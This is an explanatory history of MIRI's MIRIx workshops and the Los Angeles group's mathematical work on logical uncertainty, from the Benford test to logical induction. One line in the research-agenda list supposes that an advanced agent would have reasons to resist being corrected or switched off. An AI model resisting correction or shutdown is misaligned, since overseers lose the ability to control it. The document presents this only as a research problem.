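# Research write-ups from the MIRIx workshops

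## What were the MIRIx workshops, and where did participants publish?

The MIRIx workshops were small, locally organised meetings on the mathematics of AI alignment, the problem of making sure advanced AI systems pursue the goals their developers intended. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, announced the program in May 2014, reimbursed the organisers' expenses, and discontinued it as of 2024. Groups met in cities including Los Angeles, Prague and Kagoshima. Some participants posted notes, results and open problems on LessWrong, a group blog about rationality and AI, or on the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum (the Forum), a site MIRI built for technical research.

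### A program for finding researchers

At the start of 2014, MIRI had a list of open problems and one full-time technical researcher. MIRI wrote in its review of the year that there were "very few people available to do the work". It therefore put most of its research effort that year into attracting people and making the material easier to learn. It wrote a research agenda and a study guide, held only one research workshop of its own, and started MIRIx.

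On 29 May MIRI (2014) offered to fund mathematicians, computer scientists and formal philosophers to organise their own workshops. A group in Los Angeles had already met in April. The name MIRIx follows TEDx, the independently run offshoots of the TED talks. The first organisers had wanted to call their meetings "mini" MIRI workshops, but MIRI asked for a name that would not suggest it was running them.

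MIRI set few requirements for a MIRIx workshop. It could be a few friends reading MIRI papers together, with snacks, a whiteboard and dinner out, or several days of research on one approach. In some cases MIRI would send a research fellow to a group's first meeting, or have one join by Skype, to give tutorials and answer questions. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford held a MIRIx workshop where about eight people, including the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, discussed what a technical agenda for AI safety should contain.

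MIRI gave three reasons for paying. It wanted to get more people to know and think about AI safety problems, to find researchers to invite to its main workshops, and to find researchers to hire. It did not list publishing results as a reason. By spring 2015, MIRI was already inviting promising MIRIx participants to its summer workshops and had begun to pay especially productive ones for part-time remote research. It also hired a participant, James Cook, on contract to help run the program.

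By March 2015, 14 groups were active and around 85 people had attended at least one workshop, or about six people per group. That count includes anyone who came once, so the number who did research must have been smaller. Malo Bourgon (2016), MIRI's chief operating officer, reported that MIRI sponsored 36 MIRIx events in 2015. If the number of groups held steady, a typical group had two or three sponsored meetings that year.

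MIRI later wrote the *Alignment Research Field Guide* for these groups, advising them to start with two or three people and with their own questions rather than a reading list. When MIRI released it, one group was starting in Irvine, California, and another was restarting in Seattle.

### The Forum and LessWrong

The Forum did not exist for the first months of MIRIx. MIRI's researchers and their correspondents discussed this kind of mathematics on LessWrong and in a closed email group on decision theory, and neither suited them well. The MIRI researcher Benya Fallenstein wrote in *Welcome!* (2014), the Forum's first welcome post, that this research had never been entirely on topic at LessWrong. Another reason came up in *New forum for MIRI research*, the LessWrong thread that announced the public launch. Academics sent to LessWrong to read about decision theory had wondered why people on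 the same site were talking about polyamory, cryonics and Harry Potter.

The Forum opened in late 2014. One of its early posts, Fallenstein's *Topological truth predicates* (2014), dates from 15 November. MIRI later described these months as "privately active", though anyone could read the site and only posting and commenting required an invitation.

The public launch on 18 March 2015 loosened this restriction but did not remove it. The administrators borrowed a tiered system from MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for research mathematicians. Under the rules they drafted for the launch, a newcomer could log in with a Facebook account and submit a link to something published elsewhere. Only members would see the link until it received "likes" from members. The first like allowed members to reply to it, and the second made it public. People whose links led to good original work of their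 own could then receive full posting rights.

An outsider with notes from a weekend meeting therefore had to publish them somewhere else first. LessWrong was the natural choice, since it had hosted such discussions before and several early Forum users had written there. At least one person posted a question about logical uncertainty on LessWrong because they could not see how to post it to the Forum.

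The Forum's subject matter was narrow too. *Welcome, new contributors!* (2015), by MIRI researcher Patrick LaVictoire, defined it as the topics of MIRI's research agenda and the mathematical groundwork for them. General machine learning, mathematical logic, philosophy of mind, effective altruism and "non-technical philosophizing" were off topic unless a writer applied them directly to one of the agenda's problems.

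The exclusion of machine learning annoyed some readers. In the LessWrong thread, one commenter argued that safety research cannot develop apart from work on actual AI systems. This commenter thought the first highly capable systems would probably combine many special-purpose techniques, so theorems about idealised agents with unlimited computing power might never apply to them. A commenter who worked for MIRI replied that the problem is easier with unlimited computing power, and that it is hard to say much about the realistic version before making progress on the easier one. The MIRI commenter cited Alan Turing as having worked out the theory of computation before sufficiently general computers existed. The critic replied that Charles Babbage had designed such a machine a century earlier for practical purposes. Neither persuaded the other, but the rule now barred only "general advances" in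 machine learning, and the MIRI commenter thought that a post on whether deep learning can learn human values would be welcome.

Bourgon counted 139 top-level posts on the Forum in 2015 and attributed them to "MIRI researchers and collaborators". Most did not come from MIRIx. The eight posts that MIRI picked out at the launch were by six people, all MIRI staff or close collaborators, and none of the titles refers to a MIRIx meeting.

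On 29 October 2018 the AI Alignment Forum replaced the older site. As Oliver Habryka explained in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* (2018), the LessWrong team that built the new forum imported the older site's content, redirected its addresses and made new posts appear on LessWrong as well. An old post's current address therefore doesn't reliably show where its author first published it.

This history makes it easy to credit MIRIx with too much, so this report distinguishes meeting write-ups from participant posts. A meeting write-up reports what a MIRIx group did or worked on, such as who met, which problem they took up, and what they proved or failed to prove. A participant post was written by someone who took part in MIRIx, but there is no evidence that it came out of a MIRIx meeting. The same person could write both, particularly once MIRI was paying some participants to do research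 at home, so an author's name isn't enough to tell them apart. This report counts a post as a group's work only if the text or some other record connects it to the group.

### The research agenda

MIRI published its research agenda on 23 December 2014, seven months after announcing MIRIx, under the title "Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests" (*Our new technical research agenda overview*, 2014). MIRI later renamed it *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) to make clear that it describes one approach to alignment among several. Soares and Fallenstein chose problems that people could work on immediately, that few others were studying, that bear on alignment in particular, and that would be unsafe to leave to an AI system.

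Soares and Fallenstein compared the task to computer chess. In 1950, Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the tree of possible moves. It was far too slow to run, but it showed what a practical program should approximate. They wanted a similar description of reliable reasoning and decision-making in general. This kind of work needs no laboratory or large computer, so it suited workshops where a group had a whiteboard and could claim expenses.

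The agenda has six problem areas:

- Realistic world-models: how should an agent learn about a world that contains the agent itself, when the standard theory of induction places the learner outside?
- Decision theory: how can an agent work out what would happen if it took an action that, being a deterministic program, it will not in fact take?
- Logical uncertainty: how should an agent reason about the consequences of its beliefs when it has not had time to derive them?
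- Vingean reflection, after the writer Vernor Vinge: how can an agent justifiably trust a successor that is more intelligent than itself, and whose actions it cannot compute in advance?
- Corrigibility: what sort of agent would let its programmers correct it or switch it off, given that almost any goal provides a reason to resist?
- Value learning: how can a system learn what people value, when nobody has managed to write it down?

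The third area is the one in which a MIRIx group left the fullest record, and it takes some explaining.

### Logical uncertainty

Soares and Fallenstein introduce the problem of logical uncertainty with a box that has one chute going in and two coming out. Inside is a Rube Goldberg machine, an absurdly complicated device that drops a ball into one of the two exits. Someone who does not know which machine is in the box can use ordinary probability theory to express doubt about where the ball will come out. Even with the full blueprint, which determines the exit, that person may need a very long time to work out the answer and will be unsure until then. Logical uncertainty is this second kind of doubt, about statements whose truth follows from what a person already knows but has not yet been worked out.

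Ordinary probability theory leaves no room for it. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of a hypothesis H after evidence E as

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E),

and to fill in P(E | H) one must know what H implies about E. If H is the complete blueprint of a deterministic machine and E is "the ball comes out on the left", then P(E | H) is either 0 or 1, and the theory takes for granted that the reasoner knows which. More generally, if a statement φ logically implies ψ, then P(φ) cannot exceed P(ψ), because ψ is true in every case in which φ is. Anyone who is certain of the axioms of arithmetic must therefore be certain of every theorem, including those whose shortest proof would fill a library. The name for this assumption is logical omniscience. No real reasoner satisfies it, and in January 2015 the abstract in MIRI's *New report* (2015) conceded that "no satisfactory theory of reasoning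 under logical uncertainty yet exists".

Researchers often make the problem precise by assigning probabilities to sentences of a formal language, such as the language of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. These sentences can describe more than numbers. For example, one can write a sentence of arithmetic that is true exactly when the machine drops the ball on the left. A prior over sentences gives each sentence a starting probability, which the reasoner refines as it calculates and proves more.

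Logicians have long had a definition of an ideal assignment of probabilities to sentences, which they call coherent. A coherent assignment spreads a total weight of 1 over all complete and consistent theories, which are the ways of labelling every sentence true or false without contradiction. The probability of a sentence is the total weight of the theories in which it is true. So P(not φ) = 1 − P(φ), and the probabilities of two sentences that exclude each other add up to the probability that one of them holds. A reasoner with limited time cannot compute a coherent assignment, because it cannot tell in advance which labellings contain a contradiction. Soares and Fallenstein suggest that it can instead keep every labelling that looks consistent so far and discard each one when a contradiction turns up.

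The remaining problem is how to choose the weights, and there are limits on what any program can achieve here. Suppose a reasoner checks more and more whole numbers for some property and never finds an exception. Ideally, its probability for "every number has this property" would approach 1. But any computable method that does this for all true statements of that form must also let its probability for some other true sentences approach 0. In 2013, Marcus Hutter and colleagues defined a prior with attractive properties, and Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed the same year that no program can even approximate it. Researchers had to decide which properties to give up, and it was not clear which ones could be combined.

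Bourgon describes two demands that seem hard to do without. Probabilities should respect the logical relations the reasoner knows about and reflect the regularities it has observed.

The digits of π illustrate both. LessWrong's *Logical Uncertainty* uses the example of the googolth digit, a googol being 1 followed by a hundred zeros. The definition of π fixes this digit, but no existing computer could reach it. Exactly one of the ten possible values, 0 to 9, is correct, so a reasoner that knows this should give them probabilities that add up to 1, and its probability that the digit is odd should equal the sum for 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. These rules prevent it from giving each value a probability of 0.3, but they still let it give 0.99 to 7 for no reason, since it has no proof that the digit is something else.

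The second demand rules that out. Each of the ten digits appears about equally often in the part of π computed so far. A sensible reasoner should notice this and move toward 0.1 for each digit, and so toward 0.5 for "odd", without waiting for a proof that π is normal (roughly, that all strings of digits of the same length occur equally often in the long run). Learning from frequencies is not enough by itself either, because a reasoner that estimated "odd" and "even" from separate samples could easily get probabilities that add up to 1.04.

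A further complication with the second demand is that frequencies are a good guide only when nothing better is available. The decimal expansion of 1/7 repeats the block 142857 forever, so each of those six digits appears a sixth of the time. Yet a probability of 1/6 would be a poor answer for its googolth digit, because a short calculation shows that the digit is 8 (a googol leaves remainder 4 when divided by 6). A good method has to use the frequency for π and the calculation for 1/7, and recognise which case applies within its available computing time. The Los Angeles group's test problem, the Benford test, formalised this requirement, and MIRI's theory of logical induction combined it with the demand for coherence in 2016.

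## What did the Los Angeles group work out?

The Los Angeles group held its first meeting on 26 April 2014, a month before MIRI announced the MIRIx program. Scott Garrabrant of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) started the group with Abram Demski of the University of Southern California (USC), whom Garrabrant knew from a local LessWrong meetup. Garrabrant disclaimed any affiliation with MIRI in the notice for the meeting, but later, in *History of the Development of Logical Induction*, called it the first MIRIx. In December 2013 Garrabrant had told Demski about an idea for assigning probabilities to logical sentences, and Demski turned out to be almost the only other person working on the same problem.

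By the next meeting, on 14 June at a USC institute in Playa Vista, the group was using the MIRIx name and MIRI was paying for the food. Garrabrant expected to spend the day on how an agent should assign probabilities to logical statements and to statements about its own probabilities. Newcomers needed some mathematics but no experience in AI. The organisers considered making an approximate reasoner fast enough for practical use off topic, because they wanted their research to reduce existential risk and thought such work might increase it.

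### The first proposal

Garrabrant's idea, set out in *Maximize Worst Case Bayes Score*, was a prior over sentences that does as well as possible in the worst case. Call each consistent way of labelling all sentences true or false a world. Give every sentence φ a fixed positive weight μ(φ), with the weights adding up to 1. The score of a probability assignment P in a world M is then

Bayes(M, P) = Σ μ(φ) log₂ P(φ) over the sentences true in M + Σ μ(φ) log₂(1 − P(φ)) over the sentences false in M.

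A perfect guesser would score 0, and an assignment that gives every sentence a probability of 1/2 scores −1 in every world. Garrabrant imagined an adversary who sees an assignment P and picks the world where P scores worst, and he chose the P with the highest worst score.

Garrabrant proved that exactly one such P exists and that it is coherent. To see why it is coherent, suppose P(φ) differs from P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ). Then one can adjust the three numbers until they add up, in a way that raises the score by the same amount in every world, so the best P can't have such a mismatch. Garrabrant also conjectured that a reasoner could start from 1/2 everywhere, repair one mismatch after another, and converge to the best P. Garrabrant and Demski were trying to prove this when they started the group.

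Demski had proposed a different prior in 2012. It builds a random world by drawing sentences one at a time and keeping each one that is consistent with those already kept. At first Demski thought Garrabrant's proposal was either wrong or equivalent to this. But the two priors differ when, for example, exactly one of A, B and C is true and their weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. If each draw is equally likely to produce a sentence or its negation, Demski's procedure gives A a probability of 0.375, while Garrabrant's rule gives about 0.397. Garrabrant came to think that Demski's prior was much better.

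The group gave up on Garrabrant's prior because, as Garrabrant recalled, learning "A implies B" could drastically lower the probability of B. That is the wrong direction. "A implies B" rules out only the worlds where A is true and B is false, so every world where B is true survives. Ordinary conditioning gives

P(B | A implies B) = P(B) / P(A implies B),

which is never less than P(B). But Garrabrant's prior does not condition. When "A implies B" joins the axioms, the prior solves its maximisation problem again from the start, and the new answer need not agree with the old one.

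*The Two-Update Problem* describes how the maximisation can go wrong. If A and B each have a probability slightly above 1/2, a world where both are true gets a good score from those two sentences. The worst-case rule then makes "A and B" improbable, lowering the score in that world to raise it in others. Garrabrant abandoned the prior after finding that it lacked monotonicity, a property that a prior over sentences can have.

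### The Benford test

Garrabrant and Demski had already given up on the proposal when they went to MIRI in August 2014 to talk about logical uncertainty. Among other things, they discussed how to assign a probability of 1/10 to some very late digit of π being 0.

Demski's prior could not do this either. *Results from MIRI's December Workshop* gives an example in which a property holds for exactly 90% of the numbers up to 10^100. If a number in that range is defined by a formula too large to evaluate, the probability that it has the property should be 0.9, but Demski's prior gives about 0.5 because it learns from proofs and not from frequencies.

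Soon after the visit, Garrabrant proposed the Benford test to the Los Angeles group as a new project. The test judges a method by its answers to an endless series of questions. The opening post of *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, Garrabrant's later series on the Forum, explains that any program that searches through all proofs will, given enough time, assign 1 to each provable sentence and 0 to each disprovable one, so its eventual answer to a single question is little evidence of how well it guesses. The questions therefore have to get harder faster than the time allowed grows.

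The test takes its name from Benford's law, an observation about the first digits of numbers. In many collections of numbers the first digit is d with frequency log₁₀(1 + 1/d), which is about 30% for 1 and under 5% for 9. Mathematicians have proved this for the powers of 3. Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues (2015), in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test*, use a sequence of powers of 3 that grows extremely fast, written 3↑ⁿ3. They define it by

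3↑¹k = 3ᵏ, 3↑ⁿ1 = 3, and 3↑ⁿk = 3↑ⁿ⁻¹(3↑ⁿ(k − 1)).

The first number in the sequence is 27 and the second is 3²⁷, or 7,625,597,484,987. The third is a tower of exponents containing that many 3s, and probably nobody will ever know its first digit.

Now put all the sentences of standard set theory in a numbered list, φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, and let s_n be the position of the sentence "the first digit of 3↑ⁿ3 is a 1". Let M be a program that takes a position N and returns a probability M(N) for the sentence φ_N. M passes the Benford test if

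M(s_n) → log₁₀(2) ≈ 0.30103 as n → ∞,

and if it runs within a time limit. The limit is proportional to R(N) = T(N) × N⁴ × log T(N), where T is an increasing function that lies between N and 3↑ᵏN for some fixed k. T can be enormous, but the number of arrows in it is fixed, while the number of arrows in the test sentences keeps rising.

A program that always returns 0.30103 would pass the test, but the group wanted a general method that would find this number without having it built in. The test also assumes that Benford's law holds for this thin selection of powers of 3, which nobody has proved. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), the conference version of the paper, calls the assumption likely and not very important, since any fast-growing sequence that obeys the law would work as well.

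### Irreducible patterns

0.30103 is the best answer only if the frequency is right and there is no quick way to do better on some of the sentences. The repeating digits of 1/7 fail the second condition, because a very short program can pick out every place that holds an 8.

Garrabrant and colleagues therefore define an irreducible pattern. It is an infinite set S of positions in the list such that every sentence in S is provable or disprovable, and some program can recognise the members of S within time T(N). Let W be any program, k(W) bits long, that selects part of S within the same time limit. Let r(m, W) be the fraction of provable sentences among the first m that it selects. S is an irreducible pattern with probability p if there is one constant c such that

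|r(m, W) − p| < c × k(W) × √(log log m) / √m

for every W and every m of at least 3 for which W selects that many sentences. However one selects from S, the frequency of truths has to stay close to p. With c and k(W) both equal to 1, and natural logarithms, it can stray by about 0.015 after 10,000 sentences and by about 0.0016 after a million. Longer programs get more room because there are so many of them that some will hit on unusual runs by luck.

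The shape of the bound comes from the law of the iterated logarithm, a theorem about how far the running average of coin flips deviates from its expected value. If independent flips of a biased coin decided which sentences are provable, the set would be an irreducible pattern with probability 1. A bound that shrank any faster would exclude sets generated by such flips.

A program passes the generalised Benford test if its probabilities converge to p on every irreducible pattern with probability p. To conclude that such a program also passes the original test, one has to assume that the Benford sentences form an irreducible pattern. That assumption is also a conjecture, though a plausible one.

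### Why imitating Solomonoff induction fails

According to Garrabrant, the group worked on the problem for about six months and repeatedly failed to find anything that passed. In a post in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, he described an approach that copied Solomonoff induction, an idealised prediction method that considers every program consistent with the data so far and favours the shorter ones. He wrote that "we" had expected it to work, so it was probably one of the group's attempts, though he doesn't mention a meeting.

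The method works out the correct answers to an early stretch of questions. It then draws random programs, with short ones more likely, until one quickly reproduces all those answers, and uses that program's guess for the current question. The programs can flip coins, and one that guesses "true" 30.1% of the time on the Benford sentences should, in the long run, be more likely to get them right than one that guesses at any other rate.

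The flaw is that the method selects programs for getting all the answers right together, which rewards a program for making a new guess agree with an old one. Garrabrant (2015), in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, gave a concrete case. Let f(n) be a bit, 0 or 1, that takes 2ⁿ steps to compute and that looks to any faster program like a coin landing on 1 a third of the time. The method has to predict a sequence E built from f:

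- in even places, E(2k) = f(2k);
- in odd places, E(2k + 1) is 1 if exactly one of f(2k + 1) and f(10ᵏ) is 1, and 0 otherwise.

A predictor with about k² steps for the kth bit should assign probability 1/3 to a 1 in even places and probability 2 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 in odd places.

The method goes wrong at place 10ᵏ. The program has already guessed E(2k + 1), and it now has time to compute f(2k + 1). If the earlier guess was right, those two bits determine f(10ᵏ). A program whose earlier guess was wrong will be discarded anyway, so it can safely assume that the guess was right. It copies its old guess if f(2k + 1) is 0 and reverses it if f(2k + 1) is 1. As a result, the method's probability for E(10ᵏ) = 1 switches between 4/9 and 5/9 and never settles at 1/3. The old guess was a coin flip, so it should not influence the new one.

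Demski found that an earlier version of this counterexample, made from the Benford sentences, did not work as Garrabrant had stated it. Garrabrant narrowed it to a specially chosen set of sentences, and Demski agreed that the new version worked, though neither had written out a full proof. Garrabrant also believed that the same problem would defeat any method that samples programs according to how many answers they get right. Both this claim and the method's failure on the complete list of sentences remained conjectures.

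### An algorithm that passes

Garrabrant found an algorithm that passes in March 2015 and described it as "really hacky and ugly". It predicts a sentence by finding a suitable class of similar sentences and using the frequency of truths in that class. To give a probability to sentence N, it goes through these steps:

1. It lists the candidate probabilities 0, 1/N, 2/N and so on up to 1.
2. It lists the programs shorter than log N bits that accept N within time T(N). Each program defines a class of sentences to which sentence N belongs.
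3. For every pair of these programs, X and Y, it goes through the positions up to N that both accept. It spends up to T(N) steps looking for a proof or disproof of each sentence, and stops at the first one it cannot settle. Q is the number of sentences settled, and F is the fraction of them that are true.
4. It scores each candidate P against each pair. With K(X) and K(Y) for the lengths of the programs in bits, the score is the larger of K(X) and |F − P| × √Q / (K(Y) × √(log log Q)).
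5. For each P and each Y, it keeps the lowest score that any X achieves. It then takes the highest of these over all Y, and returns the P for which that number is lowest.

X stands for the class used for the prediction, and Y for a test of whether part of that class behaves differently. Penalizing the length of X keeps the algorithm from choosing an elaborate class to suit one sentence. Dividing by the length of Y gives less weight to odd frequencies that appear only in elaborately chosen subsets. The algorithm can learn because it has more time at sentence N than it had at earlier sentences, so it can check its earlier guesses.

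Suppose the algorithm has settled 10,000 sentences, 30.1% of them are true, and K(Y) is 1. With natural logarithms, √(log log 10,000) is about 1.49. The deviation part of the score is then 0.199 × 100 / 1.49, or about 13.4, for the candidate 0.5, and 0.001 × 100 / 1.49, or about 0.07, for the candidate 0.30. But a realistic program is much longer than one bit. If Y takes 100 bits, this part of the score for 0.5 falls to 0.13, and the algorithm needs far more data before it can reject that candidate.

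The proof that the algorithm passes the generalised test uses the program Z that recognises the irreducible pattern S. One lemma substitutes Z for X. For any Y, the sentences that both Z and Y accept form a subset of S, so F stays close to p by the definition of an irreducible pattern. A candidate next to p therefore always scores below some constant C, however large N becomes.

In the other lemma, Z replaces Y and the candidate differs from p by at least ε. Any X of C bits or more scores at least C from its length alone, so only finitely many shorter programs need checking. For each of those that still matters, the sentences it shares with Z are again a selection from S, so F approaches p while Q grows. The deviation part of the score then grows roughly like ε√Q / (K(Z) × √(log log Q)) and eventually exceeds C.

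The theorem follows from the two lemmas. The algorithm returns the candidate with the lowest score, and that score must be below C. For large enough N, every candidate with a score below C lies within ε of p. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, the algorithm's probabilities converge to p.

### From the group's problem to a paper

The group's documented contribution was the problem and months of failed attempts to solve it. Garrabrant's history uses "we" for those months and "I" for finding the algorithm. Garrabrant expected the write-up to be a chore and asked MIRI for a summer job to turn the result into a paper, but became a MIRI contractor instead. The first MIRI workshop Garrabrant attended, in May 2015, included time for writing Forum posts. The *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* series dates from this period and was a draft of the paper. It counts here as a set of participant posts about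 a problem that began in a MIRIx group.

MIRI announced the result in *New paper* (2015) on 30 September. Garrabrant's co-authors were Siddharth Bhaskar, Demski, Joanna Garrabrant, George Koleszarik and Evan Lloyd. Bhaskar and Lloyd were at UCLA, and Demski gave both MIRI and USC as affiliations. Several of them probably took part in the group, since so many were at the two Los Angeles universities, but the paper doesn't list who attended or what each person contributed. Its only acknowledgement is to MIRI for supporting the research. The version for a July 2016 conference on artificial general intelligence in New York added Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, of MIRI and the University of California, Berkeley, as a co-author.

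### What the algorithm could not do

The algorithm is far too slow to use. It runs its inner loop up to N⁴ times, or a trillion times for the thousandth sentence, and each pass may simulate programs for T(N) steps. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge this and present the algorithm as evidence that the property is achievable.

A more basic limit is that the algorithm gives each sentence a probability only once, when it reaches that sentence's number, and never revises it. The paper works around this by asking about a sentence ψ again in equivalent forms, such as "not not ψ", then "not not not not ψ", and so on. These probabilities converge to 1 if ψ is provable and to 0 if it is disprovable. If it is neither, nobody had shown that they converge. The paper ends by asking whether some program can pass the generalised test and also converge, on every sentence, to a coherent set of probabilities.

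Undecidable sentences, which the axioms neither prove nor disprove, were a problem for the test because an irreducible pattern cannot contain any. In *Benford Test with Gaps*, Garrabrant considered patterns in which sentences appear to be randomly true with probability p, false with probability q, and undecidable otherwise. He proved that no program can always make its probabilities converge to the natural target, p/(p + q), which is the frequency of truths among the decidable sentences.

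The proof builds a pattern that refers to the program being tested. It starts with sentences that are true, false or undecidable with probability 1/3 each, so the program M should converge to 1/2. It then adds an alternative to the nth sentence, so that the sentence is also true if M gives probabilities below 3/5 at least n times. If M goes below 3/5 only finitely often, the change affects only finitely many sentences, so the right limit is still 1/2 and M must go below 3/5 infinitely often, which is a contradiction. If M goes below 3/5 infinitely often, every undecidable sentence becomes true. At least two thirds of the sentences are then true, so M should converge to 2/3 or more, which it can't do while it keeps returning to values below 3/5.

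Garrabrant therefore required only that the probabilities approach the interval from p to 1 − q. For the pattern above, a program can meet this weaker requirement by always answering 3/5. Its answer never goes below 3/5, so the undecidable sentences stay undecidable, and 3/5 lies between 1/3 and 2/3.

When Garrabrant wrote the post, no known algorithm had the weaker property in general. Every known way of passing the Benford test stopped examining a class at the first sentence that looked undecidable, as step 3 of the algorithm does. Stopping there prevents a bias toward true sentences, which would be overrepresented among the sentences settled first if their proofs tended to be shorter than the disproofs of false ones. Garrabrant suspected that stopping early also kept these algorithms from being coherent.

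## How did the Los Angeles work enter MIRI's research agenda?

Logical uncertainty was already on MIRI's agenda when Garrabrant found the Benford algorithm. The Los Angeles group added a precise version of one part of the problem, and Garrabrant took it to MIRI. In 2015 he recast the algorithm, whose probabilities for a single sentence might never settle, to fit the same framework as Demski's prior. He then had one method that learned frequencies and another with limit coherence, meaning that its probabilities converge to values that obey the laws of logic and probability. According to *History of the Development of Logical Induction*, he next wanted a single method that did both. He hoped that such a method would have to be less of a hack.

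Malo Bourgon said that dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems was probably MIRI's most important research advance of 2015. One subproblem is to respect logical relations between claims, and the other is to reflect observed frequencies. MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* (2016) announced a solution to each. By then MIRI regarded the Benford paper as a limited early version of the work on frequencies, and a newer paper had replaced it.

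### Inductive coherence

Limit coherence applies only to the probabilities a method eventually settles on, so a method could have it and still be certain of two contradictory claims about a slow program's output until it had run the program. In July 2015, at MIRI's summer fellows program, Garrabrant defined a stronger property, inductive coherence, as a step toward the combined method.

Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, consider a method M that gives a sentence φ the probability Mₙ(φ) on day n. They call a sequence of sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on quickly computable if a program can write down φₙ in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. With ⊥ standing for a contradiction, M is inductively coherent if:

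- Mₙ(⊥) → 0;
- Mₙ(φₙ) converges for every quickly computable sequence in which each sentence provably implies the next;
- Mₙ(φₙ) + Mₙ(ψₙ) + Mₙ(χₙ) → 1 for any three quickly computable sequences where, for each n, one can prove that exactly one of φₙ, ψₙ and χₙ is true.

Suppose every φₙ is a theorem. Then exactly one of φₙ, ⊥ and ⊥ is true, so the condition on sums gives Mₙ(φₙ) + 2Mₙ(⊥) → 1. Since Mₙ(⊥) → 0, it follows that Mₙ(φₙ) → 1. From some day onward, M therefore has to give each φₙ a high probability on day n, even though the shortest proof of φₙ may be far too long for anyone to find by then.

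Garrabrant had no algorithm with this property. A couple of months later, Fallenstein showed that a modified version of Demski's prior has it. The modified prior draws random programs instead of single sentences, with short programs more likely. It treats a program's output as a list of claims and accepts the whole list if it is consistent with everything accepted so far. On day n, the computable version draws 2ⁿ programs, runs each for 2ⁿ steps, and looks for contradictions with proofs of length at most 2ⁿ.

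A large enough draw will almost certainly include a program that prints the theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on. Any list that conflicts with this program's output must contain a mistake, which the search eventually exposes. From then on, the method accepts the entire list of theorems, including those whose proofs it can't yet find.

Garrabrant and colleagues wrote that they had no reason to expect an inductively coherent method to assign a probability of 10% to the claim that a digit very far into the decimal expansion of π is a 7.

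### Sleeping experts and late answers

At a seminar in Berkeley in November 2015, Garrabrant presented a much cleaner algorithm that passed the Benford test. He built it from "sleeping experts", which are hypotheses that assign probabilities to sentences but may make no prediction on some days. A sleeping expert can cover only, say, the first digits of powers of 3, whereas a program in the failed imitation of Solomonoff induction had to get every earlier question right.

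Garrabrant joined MIRI full time in December and took on a harder version of the test, which this algorithm failed. He solved it in January 2016 using a lemma that Jessica Taylor, a MIRI researcher since August, had proved for another purpose. He and Taylor began writing a paper, presumably the one that appeared in April with Soares as a third author.

Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016), in *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, study forecasters that predict a sequence of outcomes and may abstain. Feedback arrives late, and the delays can grow without limit, as they do when each computation is much longer than the last. The usual way to compare forecasters is to add up their errors, but the paper gives an example where this fails.

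A fair coin determines the first outcome, a second coin the next 10, a third the next 100, and so on. Forecasters have to make all their predictions about a coin before they learn how it landed. The best prediction is always 1/2, which gives a squared error of 1/4 per outcome. After four coins, or 1,111 outcomes, a forecaster that always answers 1/2 has a total error of about 278. A gambler that always predicts heads with certainty has a total error of at most 111 if the fourth coin lands heads, which looks far better, but at least 1,000 if it lands tails. Each coin determines more outcomes than all the earlier coins combined, so the lead keeps changing and the totals never identify the better forecaster. Giving less weight to later predictions fixes this example but fails when the runs grow faster.

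The paper's algorithm, EvOp, compares two forecasters only on a subset of their predictions, chosen so that each prediction is made after the feedback on the previous one has arrived. In the example, this allows at most one prediction per coin. EvOp compares each forecaster with every rival and follows the one whose worst result is best, much as the first Benford algorithm chose among its candidates. EvOp converges to the best possible predictions on any subsequence where at least one available forecaster makes them.

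It may take an extremely long time to do so. The paper concedes that calling its bounds on the time "weak" is "an understatement". The theorem also covers only random environments, not deterministic computations such as the digits of π. Extending it to those would require a definition of what looks random to a reasoner with limited computing power, and Garrabrant and colleagues did not have a satisfactory one. MIRI therefore somewhat overstated its progress on frequencies when it said it could now solve each subproblem in isolation.

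The two solutions were hard to combine because they learn in different ways. The modified Demski prior learns from contradictions, but a wrong frequency for the digits of π doesn't produce one. EvOp learns from the forecasters' past scores, but its probabilities for "odd" and "even" don't have to add up to 1. Bourgon wrote that the approaches "seemed to preclude each other", though nobody had proved that they did.

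### A gambler who cannot win

Garrabrant found the connection in February 2016 while walking to work. He imagined a gambler with finite starting wealth who sees a method's probabilities each day and can choose whether to bet at those odds. If the probabilities fail the Benford test or are not coherent in the limit, some such gambler can win without limit. A method that no such gambler can beat must therefore pass the test and be coherent in the limit.

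Taylor was the first to point out that such a method could exist if the gamblers' bets had to vary continuously with the probabilities. She and Garrabrant proved it that day and checked that continuous gamblers were enough to enforce both properties. In April, MIRI still described combining the two solutions as the remaining problem. The researchers spent six months tidying the theory, and MIRI released it on 12 September. According to Garrabrant, they were unsure for much of that time whether to make the result public.

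The idea of testing beliefs with bets is much older. In the 1930s, Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti defended the laws of probability with "Dutch books", sets of bets that lose money however things turn out and that only someone whose beliefs break those laws will accept. But in de Finetti's version, a bookmaker can exploit anyone who doesn't know a logical fact that the bookmaker knows, so only a logically omniscient person is safe. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) weakens the test by limiting the bookmaker's computing time.

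- **Market:** a computable sequence of price lists P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on. Pₙ(φ) is a fraction from 0 to 1, the price in dollars on day n of a share in φ. The share is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if φ is false.
- **Deductive process:** a computable sequence of finite sets of sentences, D₁ ⊆ D₂ ⊆ D₃ and so on. Dₙ contains the theorems proved by day n.
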